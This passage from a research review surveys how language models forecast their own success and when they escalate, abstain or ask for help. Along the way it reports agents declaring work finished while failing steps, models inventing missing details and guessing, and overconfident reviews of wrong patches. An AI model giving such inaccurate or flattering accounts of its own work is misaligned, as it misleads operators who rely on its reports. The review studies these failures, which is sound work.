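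The profitable models gained mainly by declining more contracts, in effect raising their thresholds to compensate for inflated estimates. Their AUROC rose only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's did not rise at all. Declining more contracts can raise profit even if the ranking doesn't improve, as long as it is already better than chance. Suppose a model accepts 100 contracts, earning $1 on each of the 50 it wins and losing $1 on each of the 50 it loses. If it declines the 50 with the lowest estimates, and 35 of the remaining 50 are solvable, it earns $35 and loses $15, for a profit of $20. With a random ranking, it would win 25, lose 25 and still make no profit.

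Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices followed from their estimates. They grouped contracts by the model's profit so far and, in each group, looked for the estimate threshold that best separated acceptances from refusals. Nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of the threshold. The models were making roughly rational choices based on estimates that were too high.

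The thresholds also imply how heavily each model weighed losses against gains. With equal stakes, a model that maximizes average profit should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. If its threshold is 70% instead, it treats a 70% chance of gaining a dollar as exactly offsetting a 30% chance of losing one, so it weighs a loss 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, as heavily as an equal gain. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which is why a small fall in their estimates could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted.

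This seems to conflict with the question-skipping experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in which models almost never skipped a question, however large the penalty for an error. But the stakes in the contract experiment never changed, so a model could do well there with a fixed threshold. Models in that experiment also wrote their estimate and decision on the same line, which may have kept the two consistent.

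### Small models on command-line tasks

*Blind Spots*, from October 2026, compares a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line work. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, while the small models have 9 billion each and can run on a consumer device. All three models forecast their success on the 100 tasks of OpenThoughts-TBLite and the 89 harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the table, the average estimate is the success rate plus the overconfidence.

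| Benchmark | Model | Actual success | Overconfidence | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 15 points | 77% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 24 points | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 41 points | 63% |

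On TBLite, the models' success rates span 31 percentage points, but their average estimates span only 9. On one Terminal-Bench task, which involves login tokens for a live network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Terminal-Bench is harder, and each model's average estimate fell there by nearly as much as its success rate, so overconfidence grew by only two or three points. The models seem to have judged the relative difficulty of the two sets of tasks fairly well, but were much less accurate about how often they would succeed.

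This is a problem for escalation, because accurate estimates matter most for the cheap model that receives tasks first in a cascade. If each model kept tasks when it estimated its chance of success at above 75%, and overestimated by the same amount on every task, GLM-5.2 would keep Terminal-Bench tasks on which its true chance was above 60%, while Qwen3.5-9B would keep those above 34%.

Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a model that succeeds 73% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 27 points. Size also isn't the only factor. Tmax-9B was 16 to 17 points less overconfident than the Qwen model it came from, mostly because it solved more tasks. Its average estimate was only about 3 points lower on TBLite and 7 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

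Correcting the small models' average overconfidence would not be enough to make their estimates useful. On TBLite, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Forecasting each model's true average success rate for every task would give better scores of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from its estimates would bring the scores to roughly 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, so the two small models would still do no better than this constant forecast. As with agent A, a poor Brier score doesn't rule out a useful ranking of tasks, but *Blind Spots* gives no AUROC to show whether the models have one.

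### Better forecasts in mathematics

Large overconfidence isn't universal. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, to forecast its success on competition mathematics problems. They obtained usable estimates for 329 of 423 problems. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.86 and were close to the actual success rates over most of the range.

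| Estimated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 29 | 14% |
| 20–40% | 104 | 22% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 49% |
| 60–80% | 52 | 75% |
| 80–100% | 74 | 97% |

Across these problems, the model's average estimate of its chance of success was 53%, and it solved 52%. Its estimates were less accurate on some of the harder problems. At the seventh of the benchmark's ten difficulty levels, its average estimate was 37%, but it solved 13% of 23 problems.

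Estimates were missing for 72 replies that reached the length limit before stating a number and for 22 requests that the server rejected. The model solved 70% of the problems without estimates when it attempted them, so they were not especially hard. In some of the long replies, the model may have been trying to solve the problem. If so, it may also have partly solved other problems before giving usable estimates. That could explain part of the contrast with the coding results, for which Barkan and colleagues had switched reasoning off.

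The subject may also matter. When Yang and colleagues showed the same model its own answers and asked whether they were right, its AUROC was 0.88 on mathematics but only about 0.6 on biology questions.

They also used the forecasts to decide how much work to do on each problem. The model answered directly if the estimate was at least 70%. If the estimate was lower or missing, it used a slower procedure in which it repeatedly corrected its own work. This solved 78.0% of the problems with an average of 45,000 tokens each, compared with 56.3% and 18,200 tokens for answering everything directly. But using the slower procedure on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the forecasts saved only about 5% of the tokens. One reason is that all 94 problems without an estimate went to the slower procedure, although the model could have solved most of them directly.

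### Whose difficulty the estimate describes

A high AUROC may show only that a model recognises problems that most models find hard. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking two other models, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, to forecast gpt-oss-120b's results. Their AUROCs were 0.74 and 0.77, about the same as using the benchmark's difficulty level alone. gpt-oss-120b's forecasts of its own results scored clearly higher, at 0.86, which suggests that it had some information about itself. But the other two models may have been worse at judging mathematics, and their scores cover all 423 problems, while gpt-oss-120b's covers 329.

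Moran and Whiting reached a more negative conclusion. For one or two models per benchmark, they asked the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as the model's estimate. The average answer of all the models in the study predicted the individual model's results better than its own estimate did in six of seven comparisons, and the seventh was practically a tie. In mathematics, for instance, GPT-4o's estimates of its own results had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the average. The models' AUROCs for their own results ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. These figures come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, not the newest ones in the study.

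They also compared pairs of models, this time drawn from all 20 models, to see whether the one that answered "yes" did better than the one that answered "no". It did only slightly better, and in pairs with similar overall accuracy, the advantage disappeared on every benchmark except the mathematics set where reasoning models had been solving the problems before answering. Even there, the advantage came mainly from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. Solving the problems first may also explain why gpt-oss-120b forecast its own mathematics results better than the other two models forecast theirs.

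Shared judgments of difficulty were most accurate on the obvious cases. On general knowledge questions, the difficulty implied by the models' confidence correlated at 0.59 with the difficulty implied by their results. After Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed, the correlation fell to 0.23. Escalating is most likely to change the outcome on the questions that remained.

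An outside program can also predict shared difficulty. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a coding task reaches an AUROC of 0.84 before the agent starts.

The models' reasoning also contained information about their chances of success that their yes-or-no answers left out. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the text a model wrote while judging itself, including words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". The classifier predicted success better than the model's answers did on three of the six benchmarks. The gap was largest on legal questions, where the classifier had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) for Gemini Flash's answers.

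### How people compare

People overestimate themselves too. Barkan and colleagues did not test programmers on their coding tasks because of the expense, but they cite experiments by Cash and colleagues in which people and models answered trivia questions and interpreted hand-drawn pictures. The models were about as good as people, or better, at telling which questions they would get right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the same research and describes both groups as overconfident and their confidence as similarly informative about accuracy.

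People seem to adjust their confidence better than models do. Xu and colleagues, cited by Barkan and colleagues, found that models' calibration responds less to the difficulty of a question than people's does. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that the models in experiments by Cash and colleagues struggled to revise their confidence after seeing how they had performed, while people did not. In the contract experiment, too, even the models that became much choosier did not fully correct their estimates. But none of these comparisons involves long programming tasks, so they don't show whether an engineer would forecast the login repair better than the agent.

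### Whether newer models forecast better

The evidence for progress is mixed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models act on their confidence instead of asking them to state it, and finds increasingly strong evidence of this ability in leading models introduced since early 2024. The Claude models on BigCodeBench also improved, but the GPT and Llama models did not. Moran and Whiting found only a weak relationship between a model's overall confidence and its performance. Models that said "yes" more readily than others on one benchmark tended to do so on the rest, and Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

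None of these experiments includes Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or other leading models of late 2026. The Claude trend ends with Sonnet 4.5. The newest OpenAI and Google models tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave only yes-or-no answers. GLM-5.2 is the most recent large model to give percentage estimates on multi-step tasks, and it was still overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points.

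## Estimates made during and after the attempt

An agent that has read the code, tried a repair and seen the test results knows more than it did when it had only the bug report, so its estimates should improve. Shaikh proves that if a forecaster makes full use of its evidence, its average estimate stays level as the work proceeds. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of success on a certain kind of repair. Halfway through, half its attempts look sound and have a 70% chance, while the other half look likely to fail and have a 10% chance. The average is still 40%, but the agent can now tell the good attempts from the bad ones. If the average drifts up or down, the estimates were wrong at some stage. For escalation, it matters more whether the estimates for eventual successes and failures diverge.

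### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues tested this with five OpenAI models and five Claude models on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes reported problems in real code repositories. They used 499 of its tasks and allowed up to 70 tool calls on each, which was almost always enough. The model gave a new estimate after every call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the models that they were being graded on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their repairs.

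For most models, the estimates did not improve with familiarity, although the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Estimates made after submission had a significantly higher AUROC than the first ones for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

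The Sonnet models' AUROC rose, then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. It rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, but kept rising until much of that separation was gone. Several of the models ranked the tasks much better again when they reflected on their submitted work. If a model's AUROC falls late in the attempt, an estimate made early in the attempt can be a better basis for escalating than one made just before the end, and acting on it also saves more of the budget.

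### Reviewing a finished patch

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. New instances of each model then estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the code, some saw a record of the work so far, and some saw the finished patch. All could search and read files, but they couldn't run code or tests.

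| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the tasks less accurately after seeing the patch, as measured by AUROC, but with only 22 to 35 successes per model, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex is 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. None of the differences is statistically significant, so the results are weak evidence that seeing a patch makes judgement worse, but better evidence that it brings no large improvement.

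Most of the mistakes were overestimates of the chance of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

A plausible patch can mislead a reviewer, as happened with one task in the web browser qutebrowser. The agent had to offer users a new dark-mode setting from the underlying browser engine, Chromium. The reviewer that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success, noting that the agent would need Chromium's exact name for the setting and had no reference to look it up in. The reviewer that saw the finished patch gave 82%. It listed what the patch had added, including a check for the right software version, and concluded that the "logic seems sound", but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch draws attention to how reasonable the code looks and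 away from what makes the task hard.

### Doubt that comes too evenly

Estimates made partway through the work had a different problem, which was that they fell as the work progressed. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47% over the same period, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

Estimates fell by similar amounts whether or not the attempt eventually succeeded, so the decline alone doesn't show that the models were noticing their failures. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Claude's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52 during the work and GPT-5.2-Codex's stayed at about 0.53, while Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

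Halfway through, Claude was overconfident by only 10 points, much less than before or after the attempt, but its ranking of the tasks was close to chance. A monitor that escalated every task whose estimate fell below, say, 30% would have interrupted many attempts late in the work, and those attempts would have been little more likely to fail than the others.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

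A reviewer that looks for reasons to approve a patch will usually find some. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told other reviewers to look for problems in a patch, such as unusual inputs it did not handle, before estimating its chance of success. This lowered overconfidence from 39 to 26 points for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude.

In one case, a patch for the OpenLibrary website added one line, which put a book identifier in the list of fields that a search retrieves. The line matched the ones around it, and the ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of succeeding. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function would drop the new field before the website returned its results. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

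However, when most patches fail, subtracting the same amount from every estimate also improves calibration, without adding any information. To test whether the estimates had become more informative or just lower, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell for successful and failed patches.

| Model | Fall on successful patches | Fall on failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
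|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt only made the reviewer more pessimistic overall. For Gemini and Claude, it seems to have helped the reviewer find some real faults, but with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

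For GPT-5.2-Codex, the Platt scaling described earlier worked better than the bug-finding prompt, giving the ordinary estimates a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the prompt. It also needed no further model calls, whereas bug-finding raised the price of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. However, this model's estimates are so weak at ranking correct patches above incorrect ones that a well-fitted curve has to place most patches fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%. An operator with a threshold of 60% would keep many patches based on the raw estimates, which average 73%, but would escalate nearly all of them after recalibration. That is the right decision if the operator has only the estimates to go on, but it means the cheaper model handles almost none of the work.

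Taking the higher of the estimates from before and after the attempt gave the best ranking of any method for two models, with an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.65 for Claude, but it also gave the most overconfident estimates for both. It did not improve the ranking for Gemini. An operator could use the ranking and recalibrate the estimates, but the advantage would first have to hold up on new tasks.

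Favoritism towards their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%.

### Reviewers that can run the code

Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could not run tests, which real agents normally can. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used newer models that could run the existing tests or write their own. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites. Other agents had written the patches, so the study measures review in general, not self-assessment. All 90 patches had passed the original benchmark's tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. The table shows how many of those 55 each model accepted at three settings for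 how much work it does before answering.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

More effort helped, but even at the best setting, the reviewer accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. At low effort, Opus did no visible thinking in 18 of its 90 reviews and accepted all 18 patches, six of which were wrong.

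These rates would be lower for ordinary bad patches, since the sample contains only those that had already passed one set of tests. Accepting some of these patches may also have been correct. A separate instance of Claude Opus 5.5 compared the stricter tests with the original bug reports and judged that 32 of the 55 patches failed a test for something the report did not require. Without those 32, the sample is too small to show that high effort works better than low effort.

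Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at each setting. A rejection is less reliable, though, when bad patches are rarer. In this sample, 29 of Opus's 31 rejections at medium effort were right. If only 17% of incoming patches were wrong, the rate for Django patches that pass the original tests, about 65% of rejections would be right at the same error rates. Of the patches Opus accepted, 91% would be correct, compared with 83% if every patch were accepted without review.

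Agents checking their own work show a similar pattern. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 almost always checked their first complete solution. When they found an error, it was real 93% of the time, but many wrong solutions passed the check. The agents repaired only about half of the solutions they had correctly found to be wrong. An error that an agent has found but can't fix is a good reason to escalate, and using it as a trigger doesn't require the agent to estimate a probability.

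An agent's report that it has finished is much weaker evidence. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests agents that extend their own code over a series of steps. The agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of the steps they failed. Treated as a binary estimate, such a report has an AUROC of about 0.6. The agents rarely failed for lack of time. For six of the models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time allowed. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent that has misunderstood what the user wants is likely to write tests that contain the same misunderstanding.

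### Where final confidence works well

Final estimates can be much more useful on other kinds of task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and every measure based on the models' word-by-word probabilities averaged 0.60 or less, and after 90% of the steps all were still below 0.70.

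The researchers attribute this late jump to changes of direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and found the man only when it combined the clues. Its early confidence of 65% to 70% was in a line of search that it soon abandoned. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, agents announced such a change in 87% of attempts, and 8.5 times per attempt on average. Across the benchmarks, confidence barely correlated with the final result before the last change of direction, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

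Models should start over less often in command-line work, since commands leave lasting changes. Three of the models also attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, and they did change direction less often there. Their AUROC was already 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end.

Those final figures are far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches. The most likely reason is that the Terminal-Bench agents had run their commands and seen the output, while the patch reviewers could only read. The comparison can't confirm this, because the tasks and models also differed.

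An agent can have a high AUROC without noticing that something is going wrong. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) recorded an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model as it did household, text-adventure and online shopping tasks. Before any special training, its confidence at each step had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so an agent that grew less confident with every step would also score well. An agent can also score well by recognising easy tasks, without learning anything from its progress. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step, isolates what it learns from its progress.

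An operator deciding what to escalate may not care whether a good ranking of attempts comes from the agent or a step counter. But if the step counter ranks them as well as the agent does, the operator doesn't need to ask the agent.

Li and colleagues' models were still badly overconfident. Halfway through, their confidence averaged 77%, but they succeeded 31% of the time. At the end, it still averaged 65%. Even so, their final confidence ranked attempts well enough to be useful. A rule that flagged every attempt with a final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the attempts it flagged had failed. Halfway through, the same rule flagged nearly every attempt, and 64% of those failed, barely more than the overall failure rate of 62%.

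The researchers used the final estimate to decide whether the same agent should start again. Restarting this way gave more correct answers than having the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence dropped, for a similar number of steps. A system could use the same estimate to decide whether to send a finished attempt to a stronger model, but the researchers did not test that.

### Misreading what has happened

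More evidence helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. *EmbodiedMonitor* tests eight recent models, including members of the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 families, on 100 tasks in simulated homes. The simulator sometimes makes an action fail or undoes an earlier success without an error message, for instance by making the agent drop what it is holding.

All eight models judged their success on each part of the task more accurately after the attempt than before it. But their confidence, as measured by AUROC, distinguished correct judgements from incorrect ones better after the attempt for only five models, and worse for the other three.

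The agents judged their current progress less accurately as the work went on. Late in the tasks, they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. One agent dropped its bread, saw its empty hand and concluded with 88% confidence that it had eaten the bread, although it was lying in view on the floor. Such mistakes also affected the forecasts. When an agent wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points on average.

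### Escalating partway through an answer

An operator can also use the probabilities the model assigns to each token as it writes, instead of its stated confidence. One common measure is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favors one. Average entropy predicted success better than stated confidence in Hathidara's untrained agent, but stated confidence was the better predictor in Li and colleagues' larger models. Many commercial providers don't supply token probabilities, or supply them only after the answer is complete, so these methods mostly suit models that operators run themselves.

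In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model reasons about what to do next and proposes an action. If its token probabilities indicate too much uncertainty, a large model chooses the action for that step, rather than taking over the whole task.

Shaikh treats handing over a whole task as a question of when to stop. The estimate of the small model's chance of success starts at its average success rate and changes with each new token. Suppose the model succeeds on 60% of tasks, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next signal is three times as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, the odds fall to 0.5 to 1, or 33%. The system has to learn these ratios from past attempts with known results, because high entropy is not itself a sign of failure. Entropy can be high merely because several good wordings are available, and it can be low when the answer is wrong.

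After the last token, the threshold is the one derived earlier for a helper who can fail. Before then, the threshold also has to account for the cost of finishing the answer, which is a reason to hand over early, and the evidence each new token provides, which is a reason to wait.

Shaikh's simulation of a helper that always has a 90% chance of success, mentioned earlier, shows that waiting before deciding whether to hand over can improve results. The penalties are 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each of the answer's 40 tokens. At the last token, handing over is better if the small model's estimated chance of success is below 0.90 − 0.15 = 75%. A rule that compares handing over now with finishing the whole answer raises this threshold to 83% after the first token, because it adds the penalty for the 39 remaining tokens. Since the small model starts at 60%, this rule hands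 over 62% of tasks after a single token. The best policy also accounts for the option to decide later. Its threshold starts at 2%, rises slowly to 8% and jumps to 75% only at the last token. Compared with the other rule, it reduced escalations from 68% to 40% of tasks, lowered the total penalty and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%. With other penalties, the best threshold can fall over time instead.

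No threshold can separate a small model's failures from its successes when both produce the same signals. Shaikh simulated this by giving 30% of the failures the same signals as successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks escalated fell from 47% to 37%, even though the model needed just as much help.

Shaikh made three predictions about real models and tested two of the predictions on the 257 programming tasks described earlier, using the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The method tested was simpler than the one in the theory. It estimated the chance of success from running averages of three token signals, including entropy, and its threshold stayed constant throughout the answer.

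As predicted, the estimate improved as the answer grew, with the AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76. Individual tokens predicted success less consistently. Between about 25% and 55% of the way through the answer, the difference in entropy between successes and failures disappeared and briefly reversed. The running estimate stopped improving over that stretch but did not get worse.

Handing over partway was predicted to beat other methods given equal resources. It did beat a cascade that escalates only after the small model finishes, using 30% fewer tokens to reach 75% accuracy. With a threshold of 50%, it handed over 37% of tasks, on average after 29% of the answer, and used about as many tokens in total as the small model working alone. But this total counts tokens from both models equally, although a large-model token takes several times as much computation, so handing over partway would take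 more computation than the small model alone. The prediction also covered routers that choose a model before work starts, but Shaikh did not compare handing over partway with those.

The remaining prediction, that the advantage would shrink as calibration got worse, is still untested on real models. The only evidence about it comes from the simulation with misleading signals.

Waiting for a better estimate also has a risk. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) tracks a small model's confidence on school mathematics problems that it eventually gets wrong. The longer the model reasons, the more confident it becomes in the wrong answer. At the paper's threshold, the system would escalate the problem if it checked confidence partway through the reasoning, but not if it checked at the end. Since the comparison includes only wrong answers, confidence may have risen just as much on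 right ones, and it may still rank right answers above wrong ones as well as before, or even better. The fixed threshold would still fail, because a confidence level that is good evidence of a right answer early in the reasoning may be weak evidence by the end.

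## Declining to answer and asking for help

The experiments so far mostly asked models to estimate their probability of success. An operator who lets the model decide when to escalate depends instead on whether it declines a question it can't answer, asks about a missing detail, or calls a stronger model when one is available.

### Questions that nobody could answer as written

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. One question asks how much of a drug a dog should get, and gives the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. For mathematics and science, the researchers took ordinary benchmark problems and deleted everything before the final question.

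A stronger model could not work out the dog's weight either, so many of these questions test whether a model recognizes that it needs the user's input. A reply counted as an abstention if the model said it didn't know, pointed out what was missing, or answered only part of the question. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

Abstention scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

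Reasoning training made abstention worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics and science. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, they often invented it and then solved the problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another.

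The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models recognize internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer, which may have encouraged definite replies. But they saw a similar pattern in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The early stages mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems a program can check, made it worse.

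An operator can change some of this behavior with instructions. When the researchers added a prompt describing when a model should abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without many more needless abstentions.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches models to sound definite. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the tests developers use to compare models.

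Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore does better on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that admits when it is unsure.

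Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where an agent that stops and reports that it can't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Under the threshold rule explained earlier, the model should then answer only if its confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) An evaluator can raise the target and check whether the model declines more questions, without asking it for a probability.

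The question-skipping experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggests that announcing a penalty isn't enough for models that have already learned to guess. Kalai and colleagues want to put the penalties into the main benchmarks that developers already compete on, so that a model trained to do well on them would have to learn when to abstain. Their argument shows what current scores reward, but not how much of the guessing these rewards cause.

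### What the guessing rate leaves out

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is one benchmark that does penalize wrong answers. It asks factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining costs nothing. The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + declined questions)

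The rate is how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give a right answer. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate can change quickly between models from the same company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. It can also depend on the effort setting; the benchmark's page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at only 4% at medium effort.

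A model can have a low rate and still answer few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the page, at 8%. If such a model answered 10 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 8% of the other 90, it would give about 7 wrong answers and decline 83 questions. As the first stage of a cascade, it would escalate those 83.

A model that is seldom wrong can still have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The 12-point difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly. Since it did not correctly answer 21% of the questions, its hallucination rate must be about 12/21, or 57%, which is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

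A more serious gap for escalation is that the rate counts every declined question as a good decision. A model that declines a question it would have answered correctly lowers its hallucination rate, but the operator pays for a needless escalation. The rate therefore measures how willing a model is to decline, but gives little evidence of whether it declines the right questions.

### Agents that have to notice what is missing

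Unlike with a single question, an agent doing a workplace task may discover only after starting that it is missing something it needs. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice this, using 300 tasks. Half are software changes, and half require the agent to answer a question by writing a database query in SQL.

Human experts took tasks that leading models could usually solve and hid three to five gaps in each. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. The experts chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing or by searching its files. Without a way to ask for help, the reference models could pass at most 5% of the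 time.

The agent can ask questions with a tool called ask_human. A language model plays the human and compares each question with a list of the hidden gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". The tool is stricter than most colleagues would be, because it treats very broad questions as irrelevant and fills only one gap per question.

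Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. Ask-F1 combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

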